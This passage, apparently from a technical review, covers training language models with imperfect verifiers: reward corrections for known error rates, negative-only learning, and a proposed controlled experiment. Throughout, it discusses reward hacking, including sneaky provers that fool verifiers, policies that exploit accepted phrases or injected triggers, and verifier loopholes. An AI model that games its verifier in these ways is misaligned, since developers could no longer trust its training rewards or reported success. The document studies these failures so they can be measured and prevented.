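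The sneaky prover serves to find the verifier's exploitable errors so that the next round of training can remove them. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though worse at judging the sneaky prover's. By contrast, training a policy only to reach correct answers made its solutions harder to check.

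This suggests that the gap in capability matters less if the stronger model is rewarded for making its work clear. But the researchers needed the correct answers to train the verifier and to decide which solutions to reward in each role. The method has therefore worked on problems where an answer checker could have supplied the reward, but it has not yet been shown to work where no one knows the answer.

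## Correcting the training signal for verifier errors

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can adjust the rewards to compensate instead of replacing the verifier. The usual method comes from supervised learning, where Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to train on labels that are wrong at known rates. Robust DPO applies the same idea to preference pairs.

### The backward correction

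The backward correction subtracts the false-positive rate f from the observed reward and divides the result by J:

corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / J

If the errors are random and r is the true reward, two lines show that the corrected reward is right on average:

average observed reward = f + J · r

average corrected reward = (f + J · r − f) / J = r

For the verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. An accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of correct answers, so a correct answer gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average. A wrong answer gets 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 on average.

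The correction makes individual rewards more variable. The variance is n(1 − n)/J² for a correct answer, where n is the false-negative rate, and f(1 − f)/J² for a wrong answer. The table shows how quickly the spread grows as J shrinks. In every row, a correct answer still earns 1 on average.

| f | n | J | Accepted answer earns | Rejected answer earns | Standard deviation for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
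| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | +1.19 | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | +1.29 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | +1.60 | −0.40 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | +2.33 | −1.00 | 1.63 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | +6.00 | −4.00 | 5.00 |

Dividing by J enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the correction doesn't make a noisy verdict more informative. More rollouts would average out some of the noise, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that extra rollouts did not close the gap with clean training.

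If J is negative, the correction gives an accepted answer a lower reward than a rejected one. This could let the model learn in cases where Rad and colleagues observed collapse, although a developer who knew that J was negative could simply reverse the verdicts.

### What GRPO does to the correction

In Dr. GRPO, the program subtracts the group mean from each reward. This removes f whether or not the developer has already subtracted it, and leaves

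corrected advantage = (observed reward − group mean) / J

When J is the same for all prompts, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, here 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This restores the average size of the update, but it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, just as multiplying β by J would.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction because it also divides by the standard deviation, which has grown by the same factor. In a group of eight with two accepted answers, the corrected rewards are two values of 1.29 and six of −0.14, with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62. The advantages are +1.73 for the accepted answers and −0.58 for the rejected ones, the same as before the correction.

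El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. They estimate the variance as

Z = V − r̄ · n(1 − n)/J² − (1 − r̄) · f(1 − f)/J²

Here V is the variance of the corrected rewards in the group, and r̄ is their mean, which estimates the share of correct answers. The two subtracted terms are the variance that the verifier's errors add. In the example, V is 0.44 and the errors account for 0.21 of it, so Z is 0.22 after rounding. Dividing by its square root, 0.47, gives advantages of +2.27 and −0.76.

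The estimate is unbiased, but it can be far off in a small group. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of +4.85 instead of the usual +2.65. On a hard prompt, the one accepted answer is often a false positive. With the two error rates swapped, Z is negative for such a group, because the verifier has accepted fewer answers than expected from false positives alone. The program then replaces Z with a small positive number, and dividing by it produces a very large advantage.

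### Estimating the error rates

Developers have to measure f and n to apply the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, for which they have correct answers. They spoil half of these answers by changing numbers in the mathematics or adding bugs to the code, then run the verifier on all of them. They estimate f as the share of spoiled answers the verifier accepts, and n as the share of intact answers it rejects. The policy trains on the remaining 80% with rewards from the verifier, so those problems need no reference answers.

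To estimate J to within a relative error of δ, with a probability of at least 1 − η, it is enough to have m correct and m wrong answers, where

m ≥ 2 · log(4/η) / (δ² · J²)

Estimating J to within 10% with 95% probability requires an m of about 1,790 when J is 0.7 and about 9,700 when J is 0.3, so correcting the worst verifiers takes the most labelled data. A fifth of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems gives 747 answers of each kind, which guarantees J only to within 18% and 24% for the two mathematical reward models in the experiments.

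In Dr. GRPO, a wrong estimate of J multiplies every advantage by the same wrong number. As long as the estimate has the right sign, this changes the size of the updates but not their direction.

The choice of wrong answers is a bigger weakness. A reference solution with one altered number may be much easier to reject than the policy's own mistakes, which are usually consistent with the reasoning that led to them. One of the reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of the altered solutions, but its false-positive rate on the policy's rollouts could be considerably higher.

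### Results with the backward correction

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct verdicts at known rates, so the assumptions were guaranteed to hold. They trained with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, using five rollouts per problem.

| f | n | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 74.3% | | 65.7% | |
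| 5% | 15% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

On MATH, the correction added 0.5 to 6.7 points for three models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Although each result comes from a single run, the corrected run did better in all 16 comparisons on the two datasets, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

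The reason the correction helps is less clear. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction only multiplies the advantages by a constant. The optimiser, Adam, largely cancels this constant because the constant enlarges the signal and the noise equally. The main remaining difference is a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward, and that penalty was already weak (β = 0.01). The corrected Llama runs also beat the run with perfect verdicts in three settings, by up to 5.3 points. Removing errors cannot by itself explain this gain, because the perfect verdicts had none. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation. They do not report an uncorrected run with β multiplied by J, which would be a useful comparison.

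The correction can improve results even when training uses clipping. In the 50-step test on the Llama model, it added 4.0, 5.0 and 7.7 points at three noise levels with standard clipping. With much tighter clipping, it added about one point at the two lower noise levels, but at the highest level the corrected run scored 1.2 points lower than the uncorrected one.

#### Real reward models

The researchers then used existing reward models, counting any positive score as an acceptance and estimating the error rates from the spoiled answers.

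| Reward model | Estimated f | Estimated n | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (math) | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (math) | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (math) | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (math) | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 53% | 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
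| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 53% | 23.3% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

These runs used Dr. GRPO. With standard GRPO and the variance adjustment, Qwen3-0.6B gained 2.7 points with the first reward model and 2.8 with AceMath. The same experiment included a version that corrected the rewards but divided by their ordinary standard deviation. GRPO cancels that correction, so this version should match the uncorrected run, but it finished 3.7 points lower with the first reward model. That gap looks like variation between equivalent runs, and it is larger than either gain, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as confirmation that the variance adjustment is necessary.

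All these policies had at most 4 billion parameters, and every experiment used one pair of error rates for all prompts. If the rates varied between prompts, the correction would be more than a constant factor, but estimating the rates would take far more labelled answers.

### The forward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a backward and a forward correction. The forward correction weights each rollout's gradient so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. It does this without recovering the true reward, and requires only the false-negative rate.

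A weight of n for an accepted answer and −(1 − n) for a rejected one has this property:

average weight of a correct answer = (1 − n) · n − n · (1 − n) = 0

average weight of a wrong answer = f · n − (1 − f) · (1 − n) = −J

With n at 20%, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. On average, correct answers get no push, and wrong answers get a push of −0.7 if f is 10%. Making wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely, because the probabilities add up to one. The false-positive rate affects only the strength of the push on wrong answers, so the developer doesn't need to know it. The formula doesn't divide by J, so the weights stay small even when the verifier is poor. Cai and colleagues report that the forward version learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise.

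The two weights differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do, so subtracting a group mean afterwards would undo the correction. Gupta and Joshi note that such corrections must therefore come after group normalisation. If the errors are random and J is positive, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, so the forward correction can change the size and steadiness of the updates but not their average direction.

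#### Rechecking some of the rejections

Cai and colleagues estimate n during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected, such as 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. TinyV instead rechecks every rejection and changes the reward.

Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and rejects 700. The small model rechecks 70 of the rejected answers and finds that 6 are correct, which suggests that the checker wrongly rejected about 60 in all. If every accepted answer is correct, the false-negative rate is 60/(300 + 60), or about 17%.

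The estimate is sensitive to mistakes by the rechecking model because most of the answers it rechecks are wrong. If it accepts 5% of the wrong ones, the estimate rises from 17% to 23%. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements from the same work in which a rule-based checker on MATH-500 had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. A rechecking model with error rates like the language model verifier's would put n near 47% in this example.

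#### Results with the forward correction

Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without correction in an experiment where false negatives depended on the answer's format. These errors were systematic, so the method can help even when its assumption of random errors fails. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Uncorrected errors also reduced accuracy outside mathematics. After training with noisy rewards, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the science questions in ARC-Challenge fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. The theory that random errors only slow learning does not explain this drop, because slower learning would not make a model lose what it already knew.

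### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers make one kind of error far more often than the other. For example, a wrong program may pass a few tests, but a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, from November 2026, proposes NOPO, a method that learns from rejected answers, never directly reinforces accepted ones, and does not need the verifier's error rates.

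The first part of the method is a loss for each rejected answer y, borrowed from research on making models forget unwanted content:

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + exp(β · Δ)), where Δ = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here β sets how sharply the loss levels off. Training pushes against the answer with strength 2 · sigmoid(β · Δ), which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Training therefore doesn't keep pushing hard against answers that have already become rare.

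The second part multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If it accepted 4 of 16 answers, every rejected answer has a weight of 0.25. If it accepted none, the weight is 0, because making 16 failed answers less likely doesn't show the model what should replace them. Removing this weight made the results worse.

Before training, the researchers compared several verifiers with the true verdicts. The ranges cover two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

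| Verifier and task | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20–21% | 91% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 65–67% | 83–88% |
| Constraint checks, logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| The model checking its own answers, olympiad problems | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

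NOPO had the highest share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.9% with NOPO, compared with 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% before training. For the larger model, the averages were 52.1%, 48.3% and 44.9%. The gain was small on the olympiad problems, where the verifier rejected too few wrong answers for the model to learn much.

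The comparison looks different for single attempts. The next table gives the share of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once.

| Attempts | CodeContests, untrained | CodeContests, GRPO | CodeContests, NOPO | LiveCodeBench, untrained | LiveCodeBench, GRPO | LiveCodeBench, NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% | 26.0% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
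| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% | 42.3% | 41.7% | 50.9% |

GRPO was more than ten points better than NOPO on the first attempt at CodeContests, even though about a fifth of the programs the verifier accepted before training were wrong. NOPO barely improved the first attempt there, and on LiveCodeBench it finished slightly below the untrained model. NOPO did preserve and extend the range of problems the model could solve, but a user who samples many programs still has to find the correct one, and NOPO is meant for tasks where no reliable verifier can do that. Its advantage is therefore clearest when better checks become available after training, or when the goal is a varied starting point for further training.

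### When the assumptions fail

#### Error rates that drift

El Mansouri and colleagues measure the error rates once, before training. If the rates later change but J stays positive, their Dr. GRPO correction only scales the update by the wrong amount. If J falls below zero, the update points the wrong way, and dividing by the old positive value makes it larger.

Rechecking rejected answers throughout training, as Cai and colleagues do, can track changes in the false-negative rate, but it cannot detect a rise in false positives because it leaves out accepted answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* argues that false positives are likely to rise when checks are incomplete, since the policy learns to satisfy whatever the checks test.

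NOPO doesn't need estimates of the verifier's error rates, but the rejections it trains on can become less reliable as the policy improves, because the verifier then has more correct answers to reject. Valid tests don't have this problem because they never reject a correct program. Rule-based answer checkers do reject correct answers. Xu and colleagues found many among one checker's rejections, and NOPO would have trained the policy to avoid them.

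*VRPO* (2026) trains the value model, the network that predicts rewards in PPO, to filter out noise instead of relying on fixed error rates. The training partly uses signals from a frozen language model about how predictable the text is. The paper reports better results than PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions. Predictable text can still be wrong, so these signals give the value model little help in recognising errors that the verifier makes consistently.

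#### Errors that depend on the question

Using a single pair of rates applies the same correction to every question. Suppose J is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Dividing the signal by the average, 0.6, makes it 1.5 times the correct size on the first half and 0.5 times on the second, so the questions with the least reliable verdicts still get too little weight.

If the answer key is wrong on one question, J can be negative on that question and high on the rest. In the earlier example, where the key lists 43 for 17 + 25, J is −0.4. Dividing by an overall J of 0.7 makes the push towards 43 about 1.4 times as strong. The right correction would reverse the sign of the training signal for this question, but a developer who knew that could fix the key instead.

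Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on such errors, using the labels made from a model's own mistakes. They gave it the true noise rates to see how well it could do at best. With half the labels wrong, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO, whether the model had one attempt or several. It also failed on the human errors in the database task. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected examples when the forward correction was used, and 5.7 to 12.1 points below without it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the forward correction made the result significantly worse.

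The correction already used the true rates, so better estimates of the average rate could not have fixed this. Yang and colleagues repaired the labels during training, which targets the individual questions with wrong labels.

Verifier errors within a group can also be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. The variance adjustment of El Mansouri and colleagues assumes that errors within a group are independent. Correlated errors add less spread within the group than the formula subtracts, so the divisor is too small and the advantages are too large.

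#### Exploitable false positives

The backward and forward corrections each assign one value to every accepted answer and another to every rejected one. A wrong answer that passes because it contains "python" therefore gets the same value as a correct answer that passes, whatever the estimated error rates. The corrections can change how strongly training reinforces the use of "python", but they cannot make training reinforce correct answers more than wrong ones that pass this way. Gupta and Joshi report that neither method has been tested against an exploitable false positive.

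NOPO removes the direct reward for such answers, but they still benefit from passing the verifier. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, 4% are wrong but contain a phrase the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects the other 76%. If training eliminated the rejected answers and the rest kept their relative frequencies, 83% of answers would be correct, but the share exploiting the phrase would also rise about fourfold, to 17%. The exploit could spread even further in a language model, because answers share parameters and training against answers without the phrase could make the phrase itself more likely.

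## What training studies assume about the verifier, and whether they vary it

The two reports that introduced and popularised RLVR both assume that their rules are reliable. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the policy receives a reward of 10 when the checker accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. For GSM8K, the checker extracts the final number and compares it with the reference answer. For about 15,000 prompts that constrain the form of the response, a small program tests each constraint. *Tulu 3* describes the reward during training as "correctness on the train set", which is accurate only if the checker makes no mistakes.

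Tülu 3's test scores are only a partly independent check, because the same method extracted the MATH answers in training and in evaluation. Gupta and Joshi cite the Tülu 3 work for the finding that extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points on MATH from RLVR, and some of that gain could come from learning to write answers in a form the method can extract.

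The developers tried adding a reward model's scores to the checker's verdicts on GSM8K, but the checker alone worked better. This experiment compared two kinds of reward and did not test the checker's accuracy. They left more complex verifiers to future work.

### Why DeepSeek preferred rules

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoids learned reward models on reasoning tasks because policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the process. It says that its own rules for these tasks "ensure reward reliability".

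The evidence for the first reason comes from a reward model trained to score helpfulness. While the reward from this model rose, the policy got worse at programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. The team therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. This result is a good reason to distrust a learned reward for open-ended requests, but it doesn't show how often rules reject correct answers in mathematics.

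The team also made verification easier by choosing problems whose answers are easy to check. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and all 22,000 science questions were multiple choice. A letter answer is easy to check accurately, but a lucky guess is also rewarded.

DeepSeek came closest to measuring a verifier when it built test suites for 7,655 programming problems. It had a language model write programs that generated candidate tests, discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and then selected tests that caught known wrong solutions. This process checks whether the tests reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones, but only on a fixed set of solutions, and it does not estimate how many errors remain. DeepSeek describes the process in its account of the data for an early fine-tuning stage, so it may not have used the same suites for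 rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Later open models

*Olmo 3* defines the verifier as a check of whether the response matches the "ground-truth answer". It also compares two ways of turning test results into a reward. The choice between them changes the reward for a partly working program but not which tests the program passes.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) pairs each verifiable prompt with its own verifier. For other prompts, a language model compares the response with a fixed reference response. That model can prefer the right response for a bad reason, so the developers trained it with a second verifier that lowers its reward when it does. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier has a similar purpose.

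| Training report | How it treats verifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | assumed |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | asserted for rules |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | asserted for rules; some test suites filtered using fixed programs |
| *Olmo 3* | assumed in the definition of the reward; scoring of code tests varied |
| MiroMind-M1 | checker replaced and training compared, without error rates |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | measured against mathematicians' grades; verifier improved in turn with the policy |
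| *Step 3.5 Flash* | second verifier added to make the learned judge more robust |

None of these entries is an experiment that sets a verifier's accuracy to several known values and trains a policy at each.

The assumption is also common outside model reports, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Gupta and Joshi mention that PRIME's developers call exact matching unhackable, and that an earlier survey presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or proof checker.

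### What the research literature covers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) collects the research that does examine these errors. Gupta and Joshi searched arXiv, Google Scholar and OpenReview for work published up to September 2026, using keywords on topics such as noise-robust training, spurious rewards, attacks on judges and reward hacking of unit tests. They also checked the reference lists of four studies of verifier errors. After screening titles and abstracts, they read the remaining candidates in full and kept 58.

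Of these studies, 46 train a policy, and 44 of those use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, and the trained policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Several central results depend on a single run or on one pairing of policy and judge. Only seven studies test a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for agents, but no training studies.

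The heavy use of Qwen models matters because the effect of verifier errors depends partly on the model being trained. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math far more than most other models, and the Llama model in the Countdown-Code experiments hardly learned to cheat. Results from one model family may therefore overstate or understate the effect of verifier errors on another.

Gupta and Joshi's review used a keyword search of English-language papers, so it may have missed relevant work that uses other terms or was published in other languages. They compare the direction of effects but not their size, because the studies differ too much in models and budgets. Because they searched for work on verifier errors, their counts can't be used to estimate what share of all training studies ignore the problem. The review also mostly excludes learned preference models, which leaves out much of the evidence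 on reward models.

#### What they ask researchers to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items for future studies to report:

- **Verifier:** its identity, version and extraction settings, which answers it can handle, and the grader used for the final evaluation.
- **Errors:** both error rates, or an estimate of J with its uncertainty, measured on what the policy itself writes when training begins and again when it finishes. They also ask for the pattern of the errors, attacks on any model-based verifier and the share of invalid responses.
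- **Training:** the oracle reward beside the training reward, the best and final checkpoints, success in one and in several attempts, and the variation between runs.
- **Evaluation:** more than one model family, comparison runs with random and format-only rewards, and benchmarks newer than the model.
- **Data:** audited reference answers, published verdicts and code, and, where a model supplied the training examples, filtering by true correctness.

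For training without labels, they also want researchers to report how often the rewards are right, since a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. If the policy's most common answer serves as the label and is wrong, most other wrong answers still won't match it, so they will be correctly marked wrong.

Two configurations of one library, with different extraction settings, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers in Xin's audit. *Where the Verifier Fails* also finds that checkers with similar overall failure rates can fail for different reasons, one by rejecting correct answers and another by failing to run on them. Reporting only "we used a rule-based checker" leaves out information that others need to reproduce the errors.

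Measuring verifier errors on the policy's outputs reveals a loophole only after the policy has begun to use it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier before training, which means feeding it many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. The paper's experiments used verifiers built with realistic bugs for mathematics, code and structured tool calls. Simple search and optimisation methods found incorrect outputs that earned high rewards. The paper advises developers to compare permissive and strict versions of a verifier and inspect the cases where their verdicts differ.

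### How the experimental designs compare

The studies that vary the verifier use five main designs, each of which holds something different fixed. The last column lists what changes together or is missing in each design.

| Design | Examples | What stays fixed | What it confounds or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Rad and colleagues; Lv and colleagues | problems, starting policy, trusted checker | real error patterns; flips of single answers and whole groups can differ at the same rate |
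| Injected triggers | Egashira and colleagues | problems, starting policy, all other verdicts | the pattern of errors and their rate, which changes as the policy learns the trigger |
| Corrupted answer keys | Zhu and Kang; Yang and colleagues | problems, starting policy, checking method | the share of wrong keys and how often the policy gives those wrong answers |
| Replaced checkers | Huang and colleagues; Zhang | problems, starting policy, most training settings | both error rates, their pattern and sometimes the definition of a correct answer |
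| Scaled judges | Mahmoud and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | prompts, starting policy, any rubric | capability, error rates, error patterns and often the judge's model family; often no oracle |

Random flips are useful for studying error rates, and injected triggers are useful for studying exploitation, but neither shows how often real verifiers make such errors. Replaced checkers and scaled judges make realistic errors but introduce the confounds in the table.

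#### Twelve judges on the same responses

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a systematic test of verifier capability. It screened 52 models as rubric judges of medical answers and selected 12 for training experiments. These experiments trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and also trained the largest on legal and financial questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 provided the reference verdicts used to score the judges on a shared set of responses and to evaluate the trained policies.

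They measured each judge's agreement with the references by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The judge with the lowest agreement in their main comparison, at 0.54, also produced poor policies. Above that level, agreement did not reliably predict how well the policy would do. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.34, about as well as the one trained with a larger Gemma model whose F1 was 0.83. The policy trained with Qwen3 8B ended with a lower score than it had before training. In that run the judge and the policy started as the same model, so shared weaknesses may have contributed.

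F1 also doesn't measure how well a judge ranks responses to the same prompt, which matters because GRPO compares those responses. The reward adds up criteria with different weights, so a judge that errs mostly on minor criteria could rank responses better than a judge with a higher F1 that gets the most important criterion wrong.

The study does not isolate the effect of judge capability, because the judges came from different families and differed in much more than size. Some runs never finished because of cost or unstable services, so the set of judges varies between comparisons. The study repeated a few configurations, but not as controlled replications, so it cannot separate the effect of a judge from chance. The reference judges may also share biases, although two human experts found no errors in 50 of Claude's verdicts.

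In their earlier experiment with two judges of Python programs, Plesner and colleagues could use the tests as an oracle, but they measured each judge only on the outputs of the policy it was training. The rubric study scored every judge on the same responses but not on what the policies wrote later, and a convincing comparison needs both measurements.

Egashira and colleagues show how to estimate the verifier's current error rates without generating extra rollouts when an oracle is available. They trained on new problems at every step and used the same 256 rollouts to update the policy and estimate the error rates. When 20% of the rollouts are correct, about 205 are wrong, so an estimated false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

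### An experiment to separate the causes

A verifier affects training only through its verdicts, so a more capable verifier can help only by making fewer errors or less harmful ones. None of the five designs separates these two effects, but researchers could do so by adding random errors to a strong verifier's verdicts until their error rates match those of a weak verifier.

The task could be newly written math problems with whole-number answers, which the oracle program could check almost without error by comparing the final numbers. The judges would read the policy's solution without the reference answer, so that their verdicts depended on how well they could follow the mathematics. Both judges should come from one model family and use the same prompt and reasoning limit. Researchers could measure each judge's capability directly as the share of the problems it can solve.

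#### A shared set of responses

Before the main runs, both judges would score the same set of responses. The set should include answers from every untrained policy and from later checkpoints of a trial run with the oracle, along with worthless outputs such as empty answers or single symbols. About 1,500 wrong answers would be enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 20% to within two percentage points, though somewhat more would be needed if many of them answer the same problem. The researchers would calculate error rates separately for each policy, since a judge's accuracy can differ greatly between models.

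After training, both judges would also score answers from the end of every run, which would show whether a trick that fooled the weak judge also fools the strong one.

#### The arms

| Arm | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | oracle |
| 2 | strong judge |
| 3 | weak judge |
| 4 | strong judge, with random flips that match the weak judge's initial error rates |
| 5 | oracle, with random flips at the weak judge's initial error rates |
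| 6 | oracle, with random flips that follow the weak judge's error rates throughout arm 3 |

For arm 4, let f be a judge's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate, with the subscripts S and W for the strong and weak judge. The program turns a share a of the strong judge's rejections into acceptances and a share b of its acceptances into rejections, where

a = f_W − f_S · J_W/J_S

b = n_W − n_S · J_W/J_S

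Suppose the strong judge has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, and the weak judge has rates of 20% and 25%. Their J values (one minus the sum of the two error rates) are 0.85 and 0.55. To give the strong judge the weak judge's error rates, the program randomly accepts 16.8% of the answers the strong judge rejected and rejects 18.5% of those it accepted. Most of the altered judge's errors are therefore random, whereas judges tend to err more on hard problems, so the researchers should calculate these two percentages separately for easy and hard problems.

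Arms 2 and 4 differ only in their random flips, so the gap between them measures the effect of a higher error rate. Arms 3 and 4 start with equal error rates, so a gap between them comes from which answers the judges get wrong, including any errors the policy learns to trigger. If the policy exploits the weak judge, the judge's false-positive rate will rise during training. Arm 6 reproduces that rise without giving the policy anything to exploit. If arm 3 still does worse than arm 6, the pattern of errors does harm beyond that caused by the rising error rate. Comparing arms 4 and 5 shows whether the strong judge's remaining errors matter.

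The experiment would measure each arm by its oracle reward on new problems, recorded throughout training alongside the reward the policy receives. Runs should continue until the oracle reward stops rising, so that a delay in learning is not mistaken for a permanent loss. Because the oracle checks only final answers, the experiment would not measure whether the reasoning is valid or how judges behave on tasks such as essay writing.

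#### Policies, seeds and cost

The experiment needs policies from at least three model families, for example Qwen, Llama and OLMo, because these families have responded so differently to the same errors. Each arm also needs repeated runs with different random seeds. In the Python experiments of Plesner and colleagues, final scores for Qwen3 8B had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between clean runs and 1.9 points with 10% of groups flipped. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and five seeds per arm, the 95% interval for the difference between two arms would be about ±2.2 points. A one-point difference would go undetected for any single policy, though pooling the three policies would help if they responded alike.

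An experiment with six arms, three policies and five seeds requires 90 runs. Each of Plesner and colleagues' runs took about 64 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI training. At that rate, the 90 runs would take about 5,800 processor-hours, plus the time to run the judges. The study of 12 rubric judges used more than 11,000 processor-hours.
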